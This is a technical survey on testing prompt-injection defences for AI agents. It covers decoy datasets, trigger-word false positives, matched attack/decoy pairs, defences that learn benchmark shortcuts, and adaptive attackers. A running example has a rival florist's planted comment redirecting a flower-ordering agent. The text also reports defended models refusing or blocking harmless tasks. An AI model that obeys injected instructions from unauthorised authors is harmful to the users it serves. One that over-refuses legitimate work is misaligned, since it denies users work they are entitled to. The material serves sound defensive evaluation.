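Suppose a user asks an agent to order flowers for an office party using a shared planning document. The user adds that Fernhill, the company's florist, may replace anything out of stock. Anyone with the link can comment on the document, including a rival florist called Daleside.

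| Comment in the document | What it shares with an attack |
|---|---|
| Daleside asks the agent to replace the roses with tulips | (This is the attack) |
| A colleague writes that guests can ignore the old start time | A typical attack word |
| A colleague warns that Daleside leaves comments for AI agents, and quotes one | The full text of an attack |
| The organiser asks whoever places the order to include a delivery code | An instruction to the agent |
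| Fernhill asks the agent to replace the roses with tulips | Everything except authority |

Decoys that contain attack words expose detectors that react to vocabulary. They are easy to write in bulk, but a detector can pass all of them and still fail on the other kinds of decoy.

Quoted attacks are common in security work. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that its detector often confused "text that talks about instructions or security" with real attacks. A quoted attack used as a decoy can still hijack a vulnerable agent, so before counting a blocked quotation as an error, a tester should give it to an undefended agent and confirm that the agent doesn't obey it.

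Detectors that have learned to treat every instruction as an attack also flag legitimate ones. *AlignSentinel* (2026) sorts inputs into instructions that conflict with the intended task, instructions that agree with it, and text without instructions. According to the paper, most earlier work treated only text without instructions as harmless. That choice reduces task completion when an agent needs instructions from outside text, as in AgentDyn, where Li and colleagues found that two detectors cut GPT-4o's completed tasks from 53% to 10% or less.

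In the last row, the decoy differs from the attack only in the florist's authority. The text of the two comments is identical, so a detector that reads only the text must misclassify one of them. Such decoys are suitable for testing agents, and defences that can see the user's request and the comment's author. A decoy can also differ from an attack only in purpose, for instance if the comment asks the delivery driver to swap the flowers. It is fair to expect a text-only detector to classify that decoy correctly.

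### From trigger words to realistic requests

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a widely used set of decoys called NotInject. They started by ranking the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, with the most frequent word ranked first. For each word w they calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is the word's rank in the harmless collection and R_m its rank among the attacks. If "ignore" were the 40th most common word in attacks and the 2,540th in harmless prompts (invented numbers), the difference would be 2,500 and "ignore" would become a candidate trigger word. GPT-4o-mini removed candidates that seemed unrelated to attacks, and three people with security expertise scored the rest, which left 113 words.

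GPT-4o-mini then wrote three sets of 113 harmless sentences, with one, two and three trigger words per sentence, respectively. Li and Liu had the model check the sentences for anything that could work as an attack, then reviewed them by hand. Each of the four open detectors they tested let through fewer than 60% of the sentences. Li and Liu compare this with 50% for guessing, but a detector that never flags anything would score 100%, so a NotInject score means little without the detection rate on real attacks.

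Newer models do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight guard models, which screen text for unsafe content in general.

| False positives by number of trigger words | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
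| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One sentence is worth 0.9 points, so most of these differences come down to two or three sentences. The models also aren't specialised in injections, which makes them less likely to react to a word like "ignore". NotInject is still useful for checking whether a change has made a detector worse. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, adding one component to the paper's pattern-based detector raised its false positives from 3 of the 339 sentences to 13.

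Li and Liu also trained a detector, InjecGuard, to avoid over-defence. They gave the detector each entry in its vocabulary separately and noted which words or word fragments it classified as attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences, each using one, two or three of these, and Li and Liu added the sentences to the training data. The finished detector classified 87% of the NotInject decoys as harmless. But GPT-4o-mini had written both the training decoys and the test decoys in almost the same way, so this result is little evidence of how the detector would handle decoys from other sources.

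In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put NotInject's trigger words into requests that suit a particular application. Each decoy starts with an ordinary request, such as a search for flights, continues with a linking phrase that contains a trigger word, and ends with a second harmless request. Their attacks have the same three parts, but the last request is malicious. A detector therefore can't identify an attack just by spotting a switch from one request to another. The decoys cover six applications: shopping, travel, films, shares, Covid questions and Python programming.

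Detectors flagged many more decoys in some applications than in others. ProtectAI's detector flagged 27% of the decoys about Python and 82% of those about travel. GPT-4o, used as a detector, flagged between 3% and 13%, but it had also written the decoys, and its own style may have been easy for it to judge.

InjecGuard flagged at least 98% of the decoys in five of the six applications. Kholkar and Ahuja interpret this as extreme over-defence, but InjecGuard also missed at least 98% of the attacks in the same five applications. A detector that was merely oversensitive would have flagged the attacks too. InjecGuard separated the two groups almost perfectly but labelled them the wrong way round, so someone could well have swapped the labels in the test. The result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

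CAPTURE's own detector, CaptureGuard, provides firmer evidence. After training on CAPTURE's decoys, it flagged at most 2% of new decoys in the three applications tested. But it flagged 21% of NotInject, even though its training decoys had been built around NotInject's trigger words. CAPTURE contains only prompts typed by a user, so it doesn't measure false alarms on the emails and web pages that an agent reads.

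### Training on 419 decoys

In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim tested whether training on decoys fixes over-defence. Their benchmark has 1,472 decoys. They wrote 600 themselves, in eight families of 75: security education, red-team framing, attack analysis, the design of safeguards, policy discussion, harmless commands, role play and technical documentation. The other 872 are real prompts from three public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. Shire and Kim picked these by topic, not by whether a detector had flagged them, so the selection isn't biased toward any detector's mistakes.

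They trained two text classifiers, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa, with and without 419 extra decoys written in the style of the curated set. None of these decoys appears in the test. The table gives false positive rates averaged over five training runs.

| | Curated decoys (600) | Outside decoys (872) | All decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 31.4% | 38.3% |
| DeBERTa, trained on decoys | 0.1% | 31.0% | 18.4% |
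| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| DistilBERT, trained on decoys | 1.2% | 39.0% | 23.6% |

The extra training nearly eliminated false alarms on decoys like those in the training set, but it had no measurable effect on DeBERTa's false alarms on outside decoys. The halved over-defence rate in the last column therefore doesn't reflect a general improvement. DistilBERT did improve on outside decoys, but the improvement varied too much between training runs to be reliable. The false-alarm rate on outside decoys showed no trend whether training used 100, 200, 300 or 419 decoys.

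A stricter threshold wasn't enough to solve the problem. Shire and Kim looked for one that would keep false positives on outside decoys at or below 10% and F1 at or above 0.95. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They tried thresholds across the whole range on DeBERTa, DistilBERT and a simpler classifier based on word counts, and none met both targets. Among thresholds with a high enough F1, the lowest average false positive rates were 22.6%, 27.7% and 24.1%, respectively. In the DeBERTa run they examined, 32% of all decoys scored 0.9 or more, so these errors were not borderline. They searched only with detectors that had no decoy training, and a threshold might do better on the retrained versions, although retraining had barely changed DeBERTa's errors on outside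 decoys at the standard threshold of 0.5.

The form of the prompts is part of the explanation. DeBERTa flagged 59% of outside decoys that contained explicit instruction phrases, such as a request to play a character or run a script, and 25% of the others. The rate also varied by source, from 37% for decoys from LMSYS-Chat-1M to 18% for OpenAssistant and 5% for Dolly. The harmless training texts included reworded prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but nothing from LMSYS. When Shire and Kim accounted for both factors, form had the larger effect and source had a smaller, separate one.

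Their results show that decoys written in one style don't fix over-defence. A more varied collection might, so the obvious next experiment is to train on decoys from outside sources, which they did not try. The prompts are also all in English and meant for a chatbot, so the rates may be quite different for an agent's tool outputs.

### Holding out decoy authors and sources

The precautions for attack wording apply to decoys too. If a developer tests on new attacks but familiar decoys, the false positive rate will be misleadingly low, even though the detection rate is reliable. Test decoys should come from people, models and public collections that supplied none of the harmless text used in development, and they should include at least one kind of decoy that development didn't use.

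Testing with decoys from a single source can also rank detectors in the wrong order. In PIDS-Bench, ProtectAI's detector flagged 8% of outside decoys and 41% of curated ones, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 24% and 10%. Shire and Kim had trained neither detector. A buyer looking for the lower false positive rate would choose ProtectAI's detector based on the outside decoys alone, but Meta's based on the curated ones alone.

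Anyone testing an agent can also get harmless text from the agent's own tool outputs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, took the correct sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo stores for each of its 97 user tasks and ran it with no attacks and no language model. This produced 339 outputs that are certain to be harmless. The detector PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input Liu tried, flagged 29.5% of them. An agent that stopped at any flagged output would fail 59.8% of the tasks. PIGuard gave the maximum score to one output that was only a notice that a password had been updated.

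Liu tested 15 detectors in this way and found that a detector's false positive rate on ordinary prose was a poor predictor of its rate on tool outputs. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages, 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. But detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. A tester can therefore learn a good deal from replaying a few hundred harmless tool calls, which takes almost no resources.

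### Making matched pairs

Even varied decoys can differ from the attacks in topic, layout or source, and a detector may use those differences to tell them apart. A matched pair removes these differences by keeping everything the same except the feature that makes one text an attack.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of pairs. It pairs each of 38,675 attacked web pages with a control, the same page without the injection. Most of the attacked pages contain injections found on real websites. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of the controls, depending on the page format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. A small detector trained on other pairs from the same collection flagged 1% to 7%.

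These pairs rule out topic and layout as clues. However, the control has nothing where the injection was, so a detector can still succeed by flagging any page with an additional instruction to an AI. It would block Fernhill's comment along with Daleside's. To build a stricter pair, a tester can put a harmless comment in the same place, as follows.

1. Decide who has authority before writing anything. In the flower example, the user's request says which florist may make substitutions. Without such a rule, nobody can say whether a comment is an attack.

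2. Write both members together, with the same author, and change one thing. Both florists' comments should ask for the same tulips in the same words. Then reverse the roles in a second pair, so that the names reveal nothing:

| | Comment from Fernhill | Comment from Daleside |
|---|---|---|
| The user's florist is Fernhill | Decoy | Attack |
| The user's florist is Daleside | Attack | Decoy |

Each florist and each request now appears once with an attack and once with a decoy. A defence can classify all four cases correctly only by comparing the request with the comment's author. Dingeto and Leeney's detector, which had learned to recognise the requests that came with attacks, would have failed this test.

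3. Have two people label every text separately. They need the user's request and the author's name, but they shouldn't know which label the writer intended or what any detector decided. Shire and Kim had a second person label 200 of their decoys blind, and the two labellers agreed on whether the text was harmless in 199 cases. Attacks need the same check. Biswas found that many "attacks" in the BIPIA collection are harmless requests, such as recommending a book, so a detector that passes them is arguably right. Texts on which the labellers disagree should be left out of the main score and reported separately.

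4. Compare lengths. In 200 pairs with no ties, the attack should be the longer text about 100 times. By chance alone, the count would fall outside the range from 86 to 114 only about one time in twenty. Adding an attack to a document and leaving the control untouched fails this check every time.

5. Give both members the same format. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared 747 pairs of harmless records in which the same text appeared alone and inside a short tool-call wrapper. The defence flagged 21% of the bare texts and 3% of the wrapped ones. For attacks, the wrapper raised detection from 86% to 98%. If a tester wraps only the attacks or only the decoys, the score partly measures the wrapper.

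6. Match position and source. If attacks always come last in a document, half the decoys can't come first. Sources are harder to match than they look. *WAInjectBench* (2025) drew its harmless texts from the same categories as its attacks, including emails and user comments, but many of the harmless emails and messages came from collections made for research on spam. The category matches and the origin doesn't. A simple check is to hide the comments and ask a person or a small classifier to guess the label from what remains. The guesses should be right about half the time.

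7. Keep related pairs, such as the four flower cases, on the same side of the split, just like variants of one attack. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) does this by giving related attacks a shared identifier and splitting by identifier.

The simplest score for such a test is the share of pairs in which the defence gets both texts right. A detector that flags everything is right on 50% of individual texts but scores zero on pairs. Checking only whether the attack scores higher than its decoy is more lenient, because a deployed detector has to classify each text on its own using a fixed threshold. In *CrackedPDFs* (2026), which tests for instructions hidden in PDF files, the main detector scored the attack higher in all 973 pairs but misclassified about 4% of individual files.

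The tester also has to decide in advance how to count refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 25% to 30% of the pages in Chen and colleagues' test. Its false positive rate was 7% to 9% on the pages it answered, and 20% to 24% if every refusal counts as a flag.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half the texts in a set of matched pairs are attacks. Attacks are usually a tiny share of real traffic, so a false positive rate that looks small in a test can produce far more false alarms than correct alarms in real use.

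Suppose an agent reads 1,000,000 documents, of which 10 contain attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. It will catch 9 or 10 attacks and flag 1% of the 999,990 harmless documents, which is about 10,000. The share of alarms that are real is

9.5 / (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

or about one in a thousand. A person who reviews the alarms will look at a thousand harmless documents for every attack and may well stop paying attention. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless document in 105,000. No set of a few hundred decoys can show that a false positive rate is that low.

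The detector in this example is also better than most. When Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, the best of the 15 caught 82% of the attacks and PIGuard caught 2%.

The calculation so far assumes that every harmless document has the same 1% chance of being flagged. Now suppose that 2% of the documents resemble decoys and the detector blocks 30% of these, close to DeBERTa's rate on outside decoys.

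| | Documents | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 95% | 9 or 10 |
| Harmless, resembling decoys | 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Other harmless documents | 979,990 | 1% | 9,800 |

False alarms rise from 10,000 to 15,800, and 38% of them come from the 2% of documents that resemble decoys. If the developer then cuts the false positive rate on the other documents tenfold, to 0.1%, about 7,000 false alarms remain, and 86% of them come from documents that resemble decoys. More testing on ordinary text then can't improve the detector much.

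The 2% is an assumption, and the true share will vary widely between users. A florist's agent may rarely read such a document, while a security team's agent may read many every day. Before applying a decoy result to a particular deployment, a developer should sample that deployment's harmless documents and count how many resemble the decoys.

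## Checking whether a defence has learned the benchmark's style

Held-out attacks and decoys can show that a defence does worse on unfamiliar material, but not why. To find the cause, a tester changes only one feature of a text and runs the defence again. If the verdict changes even though that feature has no bearing on whether the text is an attack, the defence has learned a shortcut.

### Moving the same text

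*SecAlign* (2024) describes a defence that trains a model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers that obey an injection. The training injections always come at the end of the data, and the trained model resisted injections better there than at the start.

This shortcut can also ruin ordinary work. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B with every injection at the end, and the model then completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's tasks when there were no attacks. It had learned to ignore the last instruction it read, which in an agent's prompt is the user's request, and it could return nothing. When they repeated the training with about half the injections at the start and changed nothing else, the share of tasks completed without attacks rose to 84.5%, while attack success rose only from 0% to 1.9%. The model also completed 15.5% of tasks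 when they mixed the positions but took the training answers from an older model, so a low completion rate alone would not have identified the cause.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader position test on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The test compared the original models with versions trained with SecAlign and with StruQ, an earlier defence that separates instructions from data and trains the model to follow only the instructions. Each prompt contained two unrelated, harmless exam questions from the same source: GPQA (100 science questions), MMLU (1,204 questions in 57 subjects) or AIME (30 competition problems). Any response without a recognisable answer counted as a refusal.

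| Refusals, first / second question | GPQA | MMLU | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 0% / 8% | 0.5% / 4% | 0% / 6.7% |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 14% / 66% | 6% / 90% | 0% / 13.3% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 4% / 50% | 3.5% / 34% | 0% / 20% |
| Mistral, no defence | 24% / 16% | 2.7% / 2.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 14% / 34% | 2.4% / 62.2% | 0% / 40% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 6% / 74% | 1.1% / 89.6% | 0% / 33.3% |

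The Llama rows are weak evidence of a shortcut. Their prompts put the second question in the field for untrusted data, where both defences train the model to ignore instructions, so a model that skips the question may be behaving as trained. Mistral's prompts avoid this problem by putting both questions in the user's instruction. The figures without a defence are also flawed, because they come from questions asked one at a time. A follow-up with 173 sets of five MMLU questions corrects this. In that test, the original Mistral answered at a steady rate in every position, while the StruQ version's response rate fell sharply from the second question on.

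A tester can also attribute the same text to different sources and compare the model's responses. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to resist injections and then gave it a sentence telling it to drop its restrictions. The original model refused 100% of forbidden requests when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the developer. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2%, so fine-tuning had nearly removed the distinction between the two sources. Refusing wasn't clearly wrong, though, because the developer's instructions in this test contradicted themselves.

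In a separate experiment on Llama-3, the researchers fixed one shortcut with extra training examples and then found another. Adding a little general text before the developer's main instruction cut the model's success rate against one attack from 100% to below 50%. They warn that there may always be another shortcut to fix.

### Adding and removing trigger words

Li, Yu and colleagues tested models on the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words each. They asked the models to judge whether each sentence was an injection. Without a defence, Llama-3 wrongly flagged 7% of the sentences. The rate rose to 12% with StruQ and 16% with SecAlign. On Mistral, StruQ raised the rate from 3% to 15%, but SecAlign lowered it to zero.

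They also tested five separate detectors, and ran these again after deleting the trigger words.

| Harmless texts flagged | Ordinary prompts | NotInject sentences | Same sentences, triggers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

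The study's main finding is that a trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from comparing the first two columns, which contain different prompts, and only ProtectAI and LakeraGuard come near it. The last two columns are a better comparison because they cover the same sentences with and without the trigger words. Deleting those words lowers ProtectAI's false alarms by 30 points but LakeraGuard's by only 11, so something else about the sentences must also cause LakeraGuard's false alarms. Deepset's detector flags nearly all of the sentences in both columns.

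Deleting words can also leave a broken sentence, which may itself look suspicious. Replacing each trigger with a neutral word of similar length is safer. Li, Yu and colleagues describe a control of this kind that used random technical terms, and report that those terms did not increase refusals.

### Changing the topic

The same study's evidence on topics is its weakest. Average accuracy on the three exams fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign on Llama-3, and from 23.3% to 12.1% and 10.1% on Mistral. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to subjects that the defences' training data didn't cover. But five of these six averages match the results of the position test, where half the questions came second, so they aren't separate evidence. General damage from fine-tuning would also lower accuracy. A proper topic test needs equally difficult questions on subjects the training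 data covered.

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide a more useful comparison in *PIArena*, which tests eight defences on 13 datasets, from short encyclopedia passages to long reports and program code. With no attack present, the model Qwen3-4B scored 100% on questions about short passages, and 99% when a detector called DataSentinel screened its input. When the task was to find a passage within a long text, the model again scored 100% alone but 8% with DataSentinel, so the detector caused the drop. The texts differed in both length and topic, and a tester could separate the two effects by shortening the long texts.

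### Changing the wording or removing the purpose

PIArena also presents the same injected goals in two fixed forms, as a plain request and as that request surrounded by well-known attack phrases. The attack success rates on the short passages were as follows.

| Defence | With stock phrases | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 86% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 24% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 15% |
| DataSentinel | 15% | 47% |
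| DataFilter | 24% | 74% |
| PromptArmor | 60% | 77% |
| Meta-SecAlign (listed as SecAlign++) | 1% | 1% |

The stock phrases make attacks more successful when there is no defence, but less successful against most defences. The plain request works less well than the stock phrases on an undefended model, so its success against the defences can't come from its being a stronger attack in general. But the same reversal occurs with PromptArmor, an ordinary language model prompted to find injections, with no special training. Stock phrases may simply be conspicuous. The reversal therefore shows that a defence relies on them, but doesn't prove that it learned to do so from a benchmark.

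A stricter test keeps the attack technique but has a different author rewrite the text. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, argue that existing detectors are unreliable on paraphrased attacks partly because they miss the wider context. Their detector uses the user's request and the surrounding text, and they train it on simulated paraphrases. The tester should also run every paraphrase on an undefended agent, because rewording can stop an attack from working.

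The opposite test keeps the attack's wording but removes its malicious purpose. AgentDojo's standard attack is enclosed in a pair of tags and poses as an important message from the user. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) keeps the tags, greeting and signature but replaces the malicious request with a notice that a meeting has moved. A detector that flags both texts has probably learned to recognise the wrapper. Its developer could reply that any forged user message should be flagged, so the tester needs to decide beforehand whether harmless forgeries count as attacks.

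In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) remove only the harm from the attacks, making the attacker's goals random, harmless actions that the user never requested. The agent should still ignore them, so a model that merely recognises dangerous requests will fail.

### Overfitting, a harder test or a different task

Most published evidence that a defence has learned a benchmark's style comes from comparing whole benchmarks, which differ in many ways at once. PIArena, for example, reports attack success rates across five benchmarks.

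| Defence | Open-Prompt-Injection | SEP | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% |
| DataFilter | 7% | 1% | 8% | 3% | 27% |
| PromptArmor | 31% | 69% | 6% | 1% | 37% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% | 25% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
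| Meta-SecAlign | 1% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 6% |

DataSentinel stops every attack on Open-Prompt-Injection and almost none on AgentDyn. PromptArmor does well on AgentDojo but hardly anything on SEP. A buyer can't predict a defence's result on one benchmark from its result on another, and the table doesn't show why, because the test setups also differed. Open-Prompt-Injection and SEP used Qwen3-4B, while AgentDojo and AgentDyn used GPT-4o for every defence that can be added to it. WASP's live sites were replaced with single saved pages. Low attack success rates can also come from indiscriminate blocking. Attention Tracker cut average benign utility on PIArena's 13 datasets from 74% to 15%.

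In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) built a three-tier benchmark to try to isolate new techniques. The easy tier has familiar attacks on single-task prompts. The medium tier adds techniques such as emotional pressure, threats and splitting an instruction into pieces. The hard tier mixes several tasks in one prompt.

| Attacks missed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0% | 55% | 28% |
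| PromptArmor | 3.7% | 12% | 35% |
| SecAlign | 60% | 60% | 70% |

DataSentinel's fall from a perfect score looks like overfitting, but new attack techniques can't be the only cause, because its false positive rate also rose, from 0% to 40% and then 100%. False positives come from prompts that contain no attack, so the harmless prompts or the test set-up must have changed too. The reported figures are also inconsistent, since DataSentinel missed 67% of attacks on the whole benchmark but a smaller share in every tier. In the medium tier, four defences based on prompt templates flagged every harmless prompt and missed 88% to 99% of the attacks, which is close to the result you would get if the "attack" and "harmless" labels were swapped.

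PromptArmor's decline is easier to interpret because it was not trained on the benchmark, so at least part of the drop probably comes from harder material. SecAlign already missed 60% of the familiar attacks, so we can learn little from its results about how it handles new techniques.

Some failures have nothing to do with attack cues. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested defended models on the first step of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, before the agent had read any outside text. Without a defence, Llama-3-8B failed at this step in 3% of tasks. With StruQ it produced malformed output in 69%, and with SecAlign it refused in 47%. Li and Zhao attribute these failures to shortcuts, but fine-tuning that damaged the model's ability to call tools would explain them equally well. Llama-3.1-8B, a similar model, failed in only 5% of tasks with Meta-SecAlign.

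Other tests use attacks that the defence wasn't built to stop. In one PIArena experiment, the attacker plants false facts instead of instructions, so a detector that looks for instructions has nothing to find. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, 81% with PIGuard and 58% with Meta-SecAlign.

A tester can separate these explanations by retraining the same defence on part of the new material and testing it on the rest. The tester can also run an undefended agent and an untrained detector on the old and new sets. If retraining restores the score, the original training was too narrow. If the retrained defence still does badly and the untrained detector also scores lower on the new set, the new test is probably harder. The tester can also have people label samples from both sets using one written definition of an attack. If they can't apply it to both, the tasks differ.

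Akhi's work on held-out datasets included half of this control. A classifier trained on part of the unfamiliar dataset caught nearly all the other attacks in it, so those attacks weren't inherently hard to detect. But the retrained classifier may only have learned a new style, so it also needs to be tested on a third dataset.

### Training on answers that are nearly right

Wang, Zhang and Gu's own defence, PromptSleuth, ignores wording as far as possible. A language model summarises the permitted task and each task in the incoming text in a few words, then flags any incoming task that is unrelated to the permitted one. With GPT-5-mini, its rates of missed attacks and false alarms were both under 0.1% on their benchmark, and it missed 3.4% of attacks on AgentDojo. Its weak point is an injection that resembles the user's task, such as a rival florist's request for tulips when the user is ordering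 flowers.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LocalAlign*, train a model on such cases. Suppose the user asks for a true-or-false answer about whether a forecast is sunny, and the right answer is "True". In Meta-SecAlign's training, the injection might ask for a multiplication whose answer is "98", which is easy to reject because it is so far from anything the user wanted. LocalAlign's injection asks whether the forecast suggests rain, and the wrong answer is "False". The method has three steps:

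1. Train the model with Meta-SecAlign, so that it usually favours the user's request.
2. Have a language model write a new instruction for each example. It must be the same general kind of task and use the same data, but have a different answer.
3. Train the model to prefer the right answer to the nearby wrong one, with more weight on close calls.

The weight depends on the margin, m = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer). Within each batch of 256 examples, with mean margin μ and standard deviation σ, the weight is

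β = 0.1 × exp(tanh((μ − m)/σ))

An example with an average margin gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a margin one standard deviation below average gets about 0.21. The weight stays between 0.04 and 0.27, so a few extreme examples can't dominate. Searching for the most effective injected text for every example would have taken about 32,000 GPU-hours, compared with 5 for ordinary fine-tuning.

The table gives attack success on Llama-3.1-8B for the most successful of five types of fixed attack. The third column of results comes from a version trained with ordinary injections instead of the nearby ones.

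| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign, ordinary injections | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 74% | 44% | 24% | 8% |
| Qasper (questions about research papers) | 83% | 45% | 27% | 7% |
| InjecAgent | 81.1% | 13.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| MMLU | 90.4% | 8.2% | 14.1% | 0% |

The nearby answers help, but about half of the improvement over Meta-SecAlign on the first two tests came without them. The datasets and attacker goals were new to the model, but most of the attack types were familiar, such as claiming that the task is finished. The results are therefore good evidence of generalisation to new tasks and goals, but weaker evidence about new techniques. When Gong and colleagues trained the PISmith attacker against each model, it succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 65% against Meta-SecAlign and 25.5% against LocalAlign. False facts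 without instructions still worked 52.6% of the time, compared with 60% against the undefended model.

LocalAlign stayed within about two points of Meta-SecAlign on five general benchmarks, but scored seven points below the undefended Qwen3-4B on one of them. None of the five includes decoys or agent tasks, so they don't test whether the tighter training makes an agent ignore legitimate instructions in outside text.

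### The case for training on known attacks

It still makes sense to include benchmark attacks in training. Attackers copy what has worked before, as contestants did in the public competitions, and a defence that fails against published attacks fails against anybody who can search for them. Training on simple attacks can also improve security on tasks very different from those in the training data. Meta-SecAlign was trained on fixed injections in general question-and-answer data, with no agent tasks, and on Llama-3.3-70B it cut attack success on InjecAgent from 53.8% to 0.5%. *SecPO* also used ordinary instruction-following examples for training. No fixed attack on AgentDojo or AgentDyn succeeded against the resulting model, while 2.2% on AgentDojo and 4.8% on AgentDyn succeeded against Meta-SecAlign.

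Learning the benchmark's style is a fault in a defence only when the developer presents the result as evidence of broader resistance. "Blocks 99% of attacks from the collection we trained on" is a useful claim, because those attacks do occur. A claim about other attacks needs a separate test, and if the defence does badly on it, the developer can use the pattern of failures to decide what to try next.

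| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes when the same text moves | Training attacks sat in one place | Retrain with mixed positions and change nothing else |
| Deleting trigger words removes most false alarms | Reliance on vocabulary | Replace the triggers with neutral words of similar length |
| Deleting them changes little | Another cue, or general over-defence | Vary the length, format and topic of harmless texts separately |
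| Utility falls on new documents, but not without the defence | Unfamiliar length, format or topic | Shorten the documents and keep the topic |
| Plain requests beat the defence more often than stock phrases do | Reliance on conspicuous phrases | Have a new author reword the same technique |
| The defence flags an attack's wrapper around a harmless notice | Reliance on the wrapper | Keep the malicious request and remove the wrapper |
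| The agent obeys harmless requests from outsiders | It recognises danger, not missing authority | Give it the same request from the user and from an outsider |
| The agent fails before reading outside text | Damaged tool use | Compare its first tool calls with the undefended model's |
| Missed attacks and false alarms rise together | Changed harmless texts, labels or set-up | Check labels by hand, then run the old harmless texts with the new attacks |
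| Untrained detectors decline too | A harder test | Retrain on part of the new material and test on the rest |

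## Testing against an attacker who adapts to the defence

Held-out attacks and matched pairs are both limited because their writers finished them before the defence ran. The wording is new to the defence, but the writers weren't trying to beat it and never found out whether they had. A real attacker may know what protects the agent, and can try a different message after seeing one fail.

An adaptive attacker designs an attack around the defence, or revises it after seeing how the defended agent responds, whereas the text of a static attack is fixed in advance. In an exercise that CAISI published in January 2025, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks, from 11% to 81%. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed the new attacks on a random sample of user tasks from the Workspace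 environment, and the 81% was measured on other tasks there. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know the user's request or even the application. CAISI does not report how many hours or attempts this took, so it is hard to judge how many attackers could do the same.

### Knowing the defence and learning from failure

Researchers use "adaptive" for two different abilities, and He et al. propose separate names for them. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works. An iterative-adaptive attacker queries the agent repeatedly and revises the attack after each result. An attacker can have one ability without the other. For example, someone who reads a detector's documentation and sends one carefully built email is only defence-adaptive, while someone who keeps rewriting an email until it works, without knowing what blocked it,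 is only iterative-adaptive.

*Adaptive Adversaries* measures the effect of letting an attacker learn from its failed attempts. Besides the AgentBeats contest, it reports 945 simulated battles in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds, like an agent that opens each email in a new session.

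| Defending model | Attack success in the first round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

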